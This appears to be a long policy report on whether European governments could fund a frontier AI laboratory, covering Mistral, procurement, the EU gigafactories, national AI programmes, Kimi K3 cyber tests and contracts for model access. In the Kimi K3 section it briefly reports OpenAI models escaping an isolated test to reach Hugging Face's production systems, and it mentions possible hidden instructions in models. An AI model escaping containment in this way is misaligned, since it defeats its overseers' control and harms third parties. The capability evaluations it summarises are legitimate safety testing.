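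Much of what Mistral sells differs from what Anthropic sells. It adapts open-weight models for large industrial companies, including Airbus, BMW and ASML, and lets them keep their data on their own systems. *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Mistral also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed 1.2 billion euros to a project in Sweden. It plans to rent some of its capacity to other companies. Brookings sees Mistral's growing dependence on Nvidia hardware, Microsoft's financing and customers, and the sale of computing capacity as a sign of the pressure on any European company that tries to support itself with revenue from its own models.

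Investors value Mistral at about 24 times the annual revenue it expects by the end of 2026, while Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its revenue at the third-quarter pace. A company can evidently build a good business some way behind the frontier. But Mistral's revenue would have to grow about sixtyfold to support a laboratory with Anthropic's costs, and Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects companies that follow the leaders to struggle more over time. If following always costs a fixed share of what leading costs, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders, followers will lose more money every year. Mistral's growth so far does not support this prediction, though the company has never tried to follow as closely as the project would have to.

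### Where the customers would come from

Leicht expects the coalition's governments to be the first customers, along with private companies that have strict security needs. Brookings calculates that public authorities in the EU buy about 2 trillion euros' worth of goods, services and works a year. The $61 billion needed to keep a laboratory at the frontier would equal 2.6 per cent of that. This is a very large share for one product, given that the total includes roads, medicines and school meals. A smaller commitment could still help, because a laboratory can borrow against a signed ten-year contract, as an aircraft maker can borrow against orders.

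Government contracts do not necessarily reduce the burden on taxpayers, however. If a ministry replaces an American model with an equally good one from the laboratory at the same price, the laboratory gains revenue at no extra public cost. If the ministry buys more than it needs or pays above the market price, the subsidy has moved from the research budget to the ministry's. Only the first kind of sale should count as R in the formula.

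The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and the EU's own rules also restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings recommends making full use of the security exceptions. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would require public bodies to consider criteria other than price, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases.

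Leicht would go further and protect the laboratory's home market, so that private companies used its models even where American ones were available. He accepts that this would be a "recipe for disaster" if the domestic model were worse. *Import Imperatives* gives a minor example from France, where he says civil servants start meetings by struggling with a domestic replacement for Zoom, then give up and use the phone.

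Companies would lose much more than five minutes by using a worse AI model, because they use AI to make expensive employees more productive. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on programmers. In the small METR pilot, people with a model about four months newer were 1.8 times as productive at one programming task. If a fifth of the company's programming work resembled that task, having only the older model would increase the labour it needed by about 16 per cent, or $16 million a year. The domestic supplier would have to offer a discount of that size to leave the company no worse off.

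Small differences between models can add up to large sums across a whole economy. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model would raise the EU's output by 2 per cent and the protected one by 1.5 per cent. The missing half a per cent would be worth at least $85 billion a year, about two-thirds of the project's annual budget. Exporters would suffer most, because protecting the European market would not stop their competitors in Texas or Shenzhen from using the better model.

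Some protection might still be justified if it were temporary and the laboratory caught up. The usual objection is that companies with guaranteed customers have less reason to improve, and governments find it hard to withdraw the guarantee. An open subsidy would be better than a rule that made private companies buy the product. It would give the laboratory the same money, let each company choose the best tool, and put the cost in a budget where parliament could see it. Compulsory use makes more sense in a few areas such as defence and power grids, where control of the system matters more than a few months' lag in capability.

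The remaining customers would be countries that distrust both superpowers. Leicht thinks the project would have an advantage with them over "capricious Americans" and Chinese suppliers whom many consider untrustworthy. Mensch already makes this case for Mistral, arguing that nobody knows how often Chinese companies will update their models or whether Beijing will restrict their export. Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers in 20 countries and says demand is growing especially fast in Asia and North America.

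The Fable shutdown tested how much buyers value reliability, and there is no sign yet that many customers are ready to leave the best model for a more dependable one. Anthropic restored access on 1 July 2026, and its sales in the quarter that began that day were 47 per cent higher than in the previous quarter. Mistral's expectation of $1 billion in revenue dates from before the shutdown, and by September Mensch had raised it only in general terms. Distrust may still have cost Anthropic some foreign sales that its total does not show, and large organisations take more than three months to change suppliers. The project would be in a better position than Mistral if its model were as good as the best, although cheap Chinese open-weight models would still limit what it could charge for less demanding work.

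### Whether private investors would share the cost

The treasuries would pay less if private investors joined them. Leicht thinks that Europe's industrial companies have large cash reserves and would like a stake in AI, and he would offer them exclusive access or specially adapted models in return for investing. He does not include this money in the plan. ASML's and Samsung's investments in Mistral suggest that some industrial companies would invest one or a few billion euros at a time.

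Doubts about the returns on data centres and chips caused a worldwide sell-off of AI shares in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The strongest companies could still raise money. Meta set out to raise up to $95 billion, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in November.

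OpenAI had a much harder time. By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and the valuation. Shares fell again on 4 December, with Nvidia down 8 per cent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, down 12 per cent, though Anthropic hardly moved. The report of OpenAI's flat revenue contributed to the fall, as did a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before.

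Investors were therefore willing to fund the industry leader in a falling market but hesitated over the second-placed company, which had $50 billion in revenue. A coalition laboratory with no revenue could expect much less from them in its first years. Mistral's funding round is weak evidence against this because it closed in September, before the October sell-off.

A slump might help the project in other ways. Chips, data-centre space and researchers would become cheaper, and governments can borrow when private companies cannot. But winning political support would be much harder, because a finance minister would have to ask for $500 billion just after newspapers reported that investors doubted whether AI would ever repay its costs.

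Lenders might still finance the hardware if someone else took the risk. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom announced another deal, worth $63 billion, in October. A coalition could copy this structure with governments as guarantors, which would then need much less cash upfront.

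But taxpayers would still bear the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if it bought compute for revenue that arrived just one year late. About 70 per cent of the value of Anthropic's largest compute agreements is non-cancellable, according to Tully. If the coalition's laboratory also bought compute for revenue that came late, the governments would owe the lenders the full amount for chips that were losing value every month.

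## What existing national and European programmes have achieved

Governments outside the United States and China have started nearly two hundred AI programmes since 2023, some with budgets in the billions. None has produced a frontier model, but few were trying to. It is therefore fair to judge each programme by its own goal as well as by the maximalist one.

### What the CNAS index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a broad public list of these programmes, the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). To be included, a project must have government backing in the form of both a formal document and real resources, have a stated purpose that treats domestic AI capacity as a national asset, and provide computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. The minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. CNAS keeps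 these thresholds low to avoid excluding poorer countries. If a government publishes no budget, CNAS judges the project by its scale, such as the number of chips.

The index's first edition, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a blog post by one of the index's authors. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports a total of 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-year. Two-fifths of those countries had a single project.

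CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90 per cent. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor guide to computing power. For example, CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. At about $40,000 each, the chips would cost around $160 million, while the $3.54 billion matches the budget for the emirate's entire digital strategy from 2025 to 2027.

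The index is more useful for measuring dependence. In August, 63 per cent of projects disclosed at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share disclosing a foreign partner was 69 per cent in April, but part of the fall may be due to missing information. For example, the entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputer, lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify the chips, which will almost certainly be foreign.

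CNAS argues that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. Owning the chips still gives the country some protection, because it can keep using them for years after being refused new ones. Access to a rented model can end in an evening, as it did for Fable's users in June. Abu Dhabi's cloud offers less protection because Oracle, an American company, operates it.

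### The main programmes compared

Some of the national figures in this table date from 2025 or early 2026. EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers.

| Programme | Money committed | Announced | Operating | Best model | American suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | €8.2 billion for all of EuroHPC, 2021 to 2027 | 19 centres | Largest has about 25,000 AI chips | 9 billion parameters (OpenEuroLLM) | Nvidia, AMD |
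| EU gigafactories | About €1 billion of firm EU money | 600,000 chips, €30 billion | Nothing | None | Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm (letters of intent) |
| EUROPA | Computing time | Model of over 400 billion parameters | Preparing to train in August 2026 | None yet | Nvidia |
| European Future AI Lab | €800 million in private pledges | 100 million chip-hours a year, under study | Nothing | None | AMD |
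| UAE | Among the top two in the CNAS index | 5 GW campus | Over 4,000 Blackwell chips in the government cloud | Falcon, K2 Think | Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Up to $10 billion, jointly with AMD | 1.9 GW by 2030 | No site above about 240 MW in summer 2026 | ALLaM, 34 billion parameters | Nvidia, AMD |
| South Korea | About $7 billion for AI in 2026 | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips, mostly for companies | Up to 1,536 H200s used for one model | A.X K1, 519 billion parameters | Nvidia |
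| Japan | About $6.4 billion planned over five years | Model of a trillion parameters | 6,128 H200s in one public supercomputer | Japanese-language models such as PLaMo | Nvidia |
| India | About $1.25 billion | 11 projects | Subsidised pool of about 38,000 chips | Sarvam, 105 billion parameters | Mainly Nvidia |
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for computing by 2030 | Twentyfold growth in public AI computing | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI | Welsh-language model built on an Nvidia one | Nvidia |

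CNAS finds that every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the weights a model learns in training), against 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Parameter count is an unreliable measure of ability because a large model can have had little training, so the compute used to train it is a better guide.

### The European gigafactories

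The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the AI gigafactories, the EU's largest AI plan, in February 2025. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), they are meant to train frontier models without depending on the United States. The existing AI factories are smaller centres, attached to public supercomputers, that serve researchers and companies.

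The call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026. It allows for four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases. Agence Europe reports that the medium sites must start with at least 25,000 advanced chips, the number Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and grow to 75,000. The large ones would start with up to 50,000 and grow to at least 100,000. The seven sites together would have up to about 250,000 chips after the first phase and 600,000 after the second.

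If these were Blackwell-class chips, the first phase would provide about a third of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the second phase about four-fifths. The full 600,000 chips would be a fifth of Leicht's fleet.

EuroHPC will sign contracts to buy computing time from the sites, which the EU and its member states will not own. Having a guaranteed customer is meant to help the builders raise private money. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), each medium site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, and each large site up to €200 million and €800 million. EU funding totals €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second, and member states are supposed to match both amounts. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private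 investors.

Only the first €1 billion is firm, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which the member states have yet to agree. Even the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) looks too small. At Blackwell's power needs, 600,000 chips would draw about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $44 billion per GW of IT power, which would bring the total to around $48 billion.

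The plan is also late. *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*, in the Czech newspaper e15, reports that the call came more than half a year behind schedule and that the planned public support had fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion. Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets the deadline for medium sites at 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time for their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large sites has moved to 30 December to give bidders more time. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site has up to 18 months from signature to start operating. The first phase could therefore open in the second half of 2028, about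 three and a half years after von der Leyen's announcement.

Potential bidders worry most about demand. In interviews reported in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, industry experts said that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training and running models, but the experts put current demand at 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running them. They also complained that the public money covers only the chips, not the buildings, networks, staff or electricity. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

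Some companies are bidding anyway. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists consortia led by or including Telefónica, Orange and Telia, but describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics. Telia's group would split its gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, which would make it less suitable for a single large training run.

A single large gigafactory could do a frontier-sized run in about two weeks, but Europe lacks a laboratory that could fill such a site for years with experiments, failed runs and further training. A maximalist project would solve the gigafactories' lack of demand, but the start-ups, universities and ministries that the EU has promised access would have to go elsewhere.

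### EUROPA and the European Future AI Lab

EUROPA is the closest Europe has come to attempting a frontier model with public resources. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model of at least 400 billion parameters. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), the competition was meant to produce European models that could outperform the best in the world. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

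The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for one year. On the generous assumption that the whole network is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, four times the number of chips in its largest AI factory, EUROPA would have the equivalent of at most 2,500. At 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, less than a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP run used as an example earlier. EUROPA would also need the same chips for experiments and further training.

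Domyn may be able to add more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August, roughly 90 per cent of it borrowed, to expand a supercomputer it built with Nvidia in southern Italy. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, this would pay for around 14,000 Blackwell-class chips and the buildings to house them. If Domyn used the machine for EUROPA, the project would gain far more from it than from the EU's prize, but Domyn also has to earn enough from the machine to repay its lenders.

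In August Domyn was still preparing to train the model, according to Finance.ua's *ЄС витратить $449 млн на новий суперкомп’ютер для ШІ*. The EU chose a single winner and has no fallback if it fails, as aicentral points out in *Sovereign Compute*. OpenEuroLLM, an earlier EU-backed project, has trained a model of 9 billion parameters and worked on one of 32 billion, so EUROPA's 400 billion would be a large step. EUROPA could well succeed as an open model for European languages, but with this much compute it is very unlikely to outperform the best models in the world.

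France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Lab in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency values the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, which draws on the launch communiqué. The founding partners are AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. Nobody has published how much of the pledge is cash. Spread evenly, the full pledge comes to €160 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

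The seven governments are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 1 per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 if they were H100s. In principle, it is slightly more than enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. But the governments have not settled which machines would provide the hours, or whether enough chips would be available in one place for a large experiment.

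Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as working on frontier models. The laboratory's announced subjects are models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, so it is closer to a bet on a new paradigm than to an attempt to match Claude. A non-profit owned by a consortium of states will hire the researchers and choose the projects. A billion euros is a substantial sum for research that is too expensive for a university and too speculative for investors.

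The new laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a similar non-profit, the European Frontier AI Initiative, for the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. If the new laboratory is the same project renamed, it will open more than a year late and without "frontier" in its name.

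### The Gulf

Only the Emirates have announced a site close to the size of Leicht's plan. In May 2025, they and the United States presented a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, being built by the Emirati company G42. It would have enough power for roughly 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and Oracle, and its first 200 MW were due in 2026. No site that Epoch AI tracked outside the United States had much more than 240 MW that summer, so at most about a twentieth of the campus was running.

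The campus will not give the Emirates a frontier laboratory, even if they finish it. Under terms the two governments discussed in 2025, American companies would have received about four-fifths of the imported chips. The Emirates would earn money and influence from hosting American computing power, but the models would belong to OpenAI and others. The Emirates' own models, of which the Falcon family is the best known, are much smaller. In 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

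The Abu Dhabi government has a more modest aim for its cloud. It wants to run the whole administration with AI by 2027 and keep sensitive data inside the emirate. The Blackwell chips already in use could be enough for much of that.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created Humain in May 2025 to run data centres and sell AI services. Humain plans 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034, and its ALLaM model specialises in Arabic. Like the Emirates, Saudi Arabia has land, energy and long-term public funding, but it depends on American chip licences. The Gulf states avoid some of the delays of European tenders, but this would be of limited use to a project that the US government opposed.

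### South Korea, Japan, India and Britain

South Korea has set the clearest technical target, which is to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models from scratch, and planned to eliminate the weakest in regular rounds. In January 2026 it dropped two of the teams, including one led by the internet company Naver, partly because Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. If one team fails, the ministry still has others, a safeguard EUROPA lacks, but the contest also divides the country's chips and researchers.

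SK Telecom's A.X K1 shows how far even a large national model can be from the frontier. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them at a time, a common design that saves compute. CNAS reports that the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard approximation gives the compute for initial training:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

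Training A.X K1 took a fiftieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 60 per cent of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the initial training of V3, released a year earlier. The run took 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips, so at 3 dollars per chip-hour it would have cost only 5 to 8 million dollars. A.X K1 meets its goal of being a Korean-language model that anyone may download and use commercially, and does so at a low price. Its training also shows that a single telephone company can train a model with 400 billion parameters, EUROPA's headline requirement.

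Japan has put much of its effort into subsidising computing. One programme helps cloud companies buy chips, and another gives model developers computing time. In December 2025 the government planned to add about 1 trillion yen over five years for a new company that would build a trillion-parameter model, with important uses in robots and factories. A model that controls machinery well could be worth more to Japanese industry than a slightly better chatbot, and Japanese companies have manufacturing data that American laboratories lack. But the plan's five-year total is little more than 1 per cent of Leicht's budget.

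India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. The government rents chips to developers at a subsidised price, and two of the models it has supported, Sarvam and Param2, appeared at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. Both focus on Indian languages. India's public pool of about 38,000 chips is larger than that of the largest European AI factory, but many companies and universities share it.

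Britain promised in 2025 to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but it has no national model meant to compete with the leading ones. Google DeepMind, one of the best laboratories in the world, has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American and most of the computing power it uses is abroad. Britain already has the kind of people who would be hardest to hire for Leicht's project, but they work for a company its government does not control.

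### Why the programmes fall short

Lack of compute explains most of the gap to the frontier. EUROPA's public compute allocation and the compute used to train A.X K1 are both far less than a single frontier-sized training run needs.

Europe also spreads its chips thinly. IT-Online's *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (2026) lists systems in development with about 8,000 chips in Italy, 1,000 in Bavaria, 850 in Stuttgart and 400 in Sweden. Such machines suit the researchers who will use them, and every government that pays gets one in its own territory, but they would be of little use for training a frontier model.

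Language requirements probably do less harm than critics suppose. EUROPA must find good text in Maltese and Irish, which takes effort that a private laboratory could put into other work, but dropping 23 of its 24 languages would not give it any more chips.

Slow procurement does more damage because the hardware loses value while governments prepare the paperwork. SpaceXAI brought Colossus 2 to a gigawatt within about a year and a half, roughly the time between von der Leyen's announcement of the gigafactories and the call for tenders. The Commission cannot simply spend faster, since it works within a seven-year budget. Warso (2026) argues in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that it therefore tends to repackage money it has already committed. In April 2026 the Commission presented €1 billion for AI adoption as a milestone, eight years after it had set a goal of investing at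 least that much in AI every year.

Many governments have chosen a smaller goal, and some have reached it. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models. Ticino does not need a frontier model for that. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can control their data and how models are deployed and run, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. By that standard, the Swiss, Korean and Indian programmes look sensible. They would not protect a country, however, if the first premise of the maximalist argument were true and only the very best systems mattered.

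Existing programmes are weak evidence that a maximalist project would fail technically, because no government has spent enough to test one. They are better evidence about the political difficulty of funding it. EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium gigafactories by nearly three months so that member states could arrange their contributions, which come to about €400 million for the first phase. Leicht's coalition would have to raise about €110 billion every year.

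## Whether a model some months behind the frontier would be enough

Whether a model some months behind the frontier is good enough depends on what a country wants AI for. A Swiss canton can translate its documents with a modest national model, but an army under AI-assisted attack may need a much better one. Governments that call AI "strategic" usually have one of four aims in mind.

| Aim | What it requires | Would a trailing model do? |
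|---|---|---|
| Keep services running after a cut-off | A model stored at home and enough chips to run it | Yes |
| Match an adversary in war and cyber operations | A model as good as the adversary's | Only if the adversary trails too |
| Bargain with the United States and China | Something they need, or a tolerable alternative to their models | Partly |
| Share in the economic gains | The best models for firms in close competition, and inference at scale for everyone else | For many uses |

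For continuity, the number of chips matters more than the last few months of progress. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. At about $40,000 each, the chips for one such system would cost $2.6 million, which a ministry could afford. Serving a whole population takes far more chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve around a billion people. At that rate, 300 million Europeans would need about 260,000, and businesses that run agents all day would need more. The first phase of the EU's gigafactories would provide about twice that capacity if the sites used Blackwell-class chips. The gigafactories might therefore be more useful as a reserve for running models than for training them.

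Military parity depends on the adversary. Mistral's Arthur Mensch defended his company's work for the French armed forces in May by saying that Europe's adversaries were already using AI, according to Howcroft and Marchandon's *Europe’s AI champion Mistral defends military use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Russia has no frontier laboratory, and Chinese models are some months behind the frontier. A European model as capable as China's would match what either country can build, but not everything they can obtain, because attackers also misuse American models through ordinary commercial accounts.

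When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, it went to court and won an injunction. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* points out that foreign armed forces renting American models have no such recourse. A weaker model under national control might suit a defence ministry better than a stronger one whose terms can change.

A trailing model helps a country bargain mainly by making a bad offer easier to refuse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, wants middle powers to keep enough economic and military leverage to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Leicht thinks a trailing model would reduce American leverage only "a bit".

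The economic effect of a short lag is the hardest to judge. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that even a permanent two-month lag could compound as frontier models find efficiency gains and easy discoveries first. Leicht gave 80,000 Hours a reason to doubt this in the near term. If a new material takes 24 months to get from discovery to the factory gate, hearing of it a few months late makes little difference. The lag would matter more if automation shortened that period, or if the first company to make a discovery could patent it. Tiny advantages in speed already decide who profits in high-frequency trading, but few other industries work this way yet.

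### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

The best evidence on what a gap behind the frontier means in practice comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government bodies that test AI models. They tested Kimi K3 on two kinds of task in July.

In one test, Kimi K3 had to write working attacks for 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2. But the overall score includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, on any task. This result lets an attacker take over the target, and the leading models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. With only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high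 as about 7 per cent, still far below theirs.

The other test was the simulated attack on a corporate network, in which Kimi K3 got about halfway on average. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

The gap matters much less on the network than in the browser, because an attacker can try again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for two older Claude models. An attacker using Kimi K3 would need ten runs on average to succeed once, which would cost $460 if its runs cost the same as GLM-5.2's. A model that succeeded about two times in three would typically need one or two runs, costing roughly $130 on average at the Claude price. A few hundred dollars is unlikely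 to deter an attacker, although on a real network the failed attempts might alert defenders, whom the simulation left out. Trying again helps far less with the browser attacks if the model cannot do the final step at all.

Weaker models can also be very useful to defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

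A model only months behind the frontier can be much less capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 was still at the level before those jumps. A country five months behind can therefore be badly exposed just after a jump, even though the same lag matters little when progress is steady.

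### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht argues that a fast follower is never the right answer to the danger of losing access to the best models. If Washington restricted those models to its own agencies and a few favoured buyers, a follower could no longer train on their answers or even observe what they could do, and the leaders would use their private research agents to get further ahead. If frontier models are as decisive as the argument for a maximalist project assumes, the follower's own model would also be too weak to protect the country. If access stayed open, the country could import the best models and spend the money it saved on using them well.

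Leicht adds that people use "fast follower" for two very different kinds of business. One does all its own research but is four months slower, so it spends almost as much as the leader and never has the most advanced model to sell. The other copies the leader, which can save a great deal of money, but only while it can see what the leader is doing. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he forecasts that the present lag of about four months will grow as the best models become less visible.

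His reasoning holds if access is either firmly closed or reliably open, but so far it has been neither. The June 2026 cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and it covered only two models, so customers could switch to older Claude models or to OpenAI and Google. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had built Fable into their operations stopped in the middle of tasks. These businesses lacked a tested replacement, but it could have been another American model. A domestic fallback would become important if an order covered every American model.

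The value of such a fallback is like that of insurance:

yearly value = chance of a cut-off in a year × its length in years × yearly output the fallback preserves

In the invented figures used earlier, the best AI adds 2 per cent to the EU's output and a weaker model adds 1.5 per cent. The weaker model would then be worth at least $255 billion a year to an EU with no other AI, and the best one would be worth another $85 billion.

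| Cut-off of all American models | Yearly value of a fallback | Extra yearly value of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days, once in ten years | $1.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| One year, once in ten years | $26 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Permanent | $255 billion | $85 billion |

On these assumptions, a fallback is worth having even if a cut-off is short and rare, provided the EU has enough chips to run it for everyone. A frontier model's extra value over the fallback is less than the $125 billion a year that Leicht's project would cost, even if the cut-off is permanent. The table leaves out defence, and the frontier model's advantage would be larger if a weaker model delivered only a small part of the gain. Supporters of the full project have to argue that either the defence value or the weaker model's shortfall is very large.

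Leicht partly accepts this. In *Import Imperatives*, he suggests that European allies keep a company such as Mistral as a joint fallback in case the United States cuts them off. He would support the company with ordinary economic policy, but only as long as it did not become a drain on public money or an excuse not to import better models.

### Contracts for access

Leicht prefers a strategy of importing the best models on firmer terms. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They need a dependable supply of frontier models to do that.

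Leicht proposes that a country let an American laboratory build about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there within one or two years, in exchange for a promise to release its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington then planned to restrict access, the laboratory would have a commercial reason to lobby for an exemption. Leicht prefers deals with companies because governments bring other disputes into the negotiations. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after the Americans brought up food safety standards in December 2025. OpenAI also backed away from its British data centre, citing copyright and energy prices.

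He distinguishes three dangers that such contracts should address:

- A supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version. A country can protect itself by making it easy to switch between suppliers.
- A supplier may divert scarce computing capacity to other customers. Nobody can stockpile a model's future answers, so the country needs several suppliers and some data centres of its own.
- A supplier may cut the country off completely. Secure domestic sites can keep the most sensitive work going, with a weaker model if necessary.

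Many allies would struggle to meet their obligations under such a deal, since data centres in Britain and Germany take well over two years to start operating, according to the Carnegie estimates. A contract also cannot override an order from the Commerce Department. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials suspected of links to China. If so, giving an ally access helped cause the restriction. Leicht replied that access to restricted models would require shared security standards, including limits on ties to China, as well as data centres.

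Some allies have obtained access to restricted models by negotiating. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, that Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks, and that OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own cyber model. These arrangements help, but the supplier or its government can still decide who gets access.

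### Keeping a fallback at home

Woodward and Rogoyski propose combining diplomacy with a modest domestic reserve. Governments would seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, keep an open-weight model on their own computers and regularly practise switching to it.

A country starting with little AI capacity could afford the domestic part. Estimated costs are tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for data centres to run models for government and critical infrastructure, a few million for each model adapted to a national language, and tens of millions a year for testing and skilled staff. A hundred million dollars would buy the chips for about 39 systems of the size Kimi K3 needs, excluding buildings and networks. That many systems could support a civil service but not a whole economy.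 Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", and think it is good enough for much routine defence, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code.

The plan depends on somebody continuing to publish good models. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, casts doubt on whether this will last. Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly for safety reasons. Chinese models might also contain hidden instructions that testers cannot reliably find. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models alarmed many American companies. A government that has already stored a model's weights can keep using them whatever Washington decides, but the model will fall further behind the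 frontier every month unless somebody trains a replacement.

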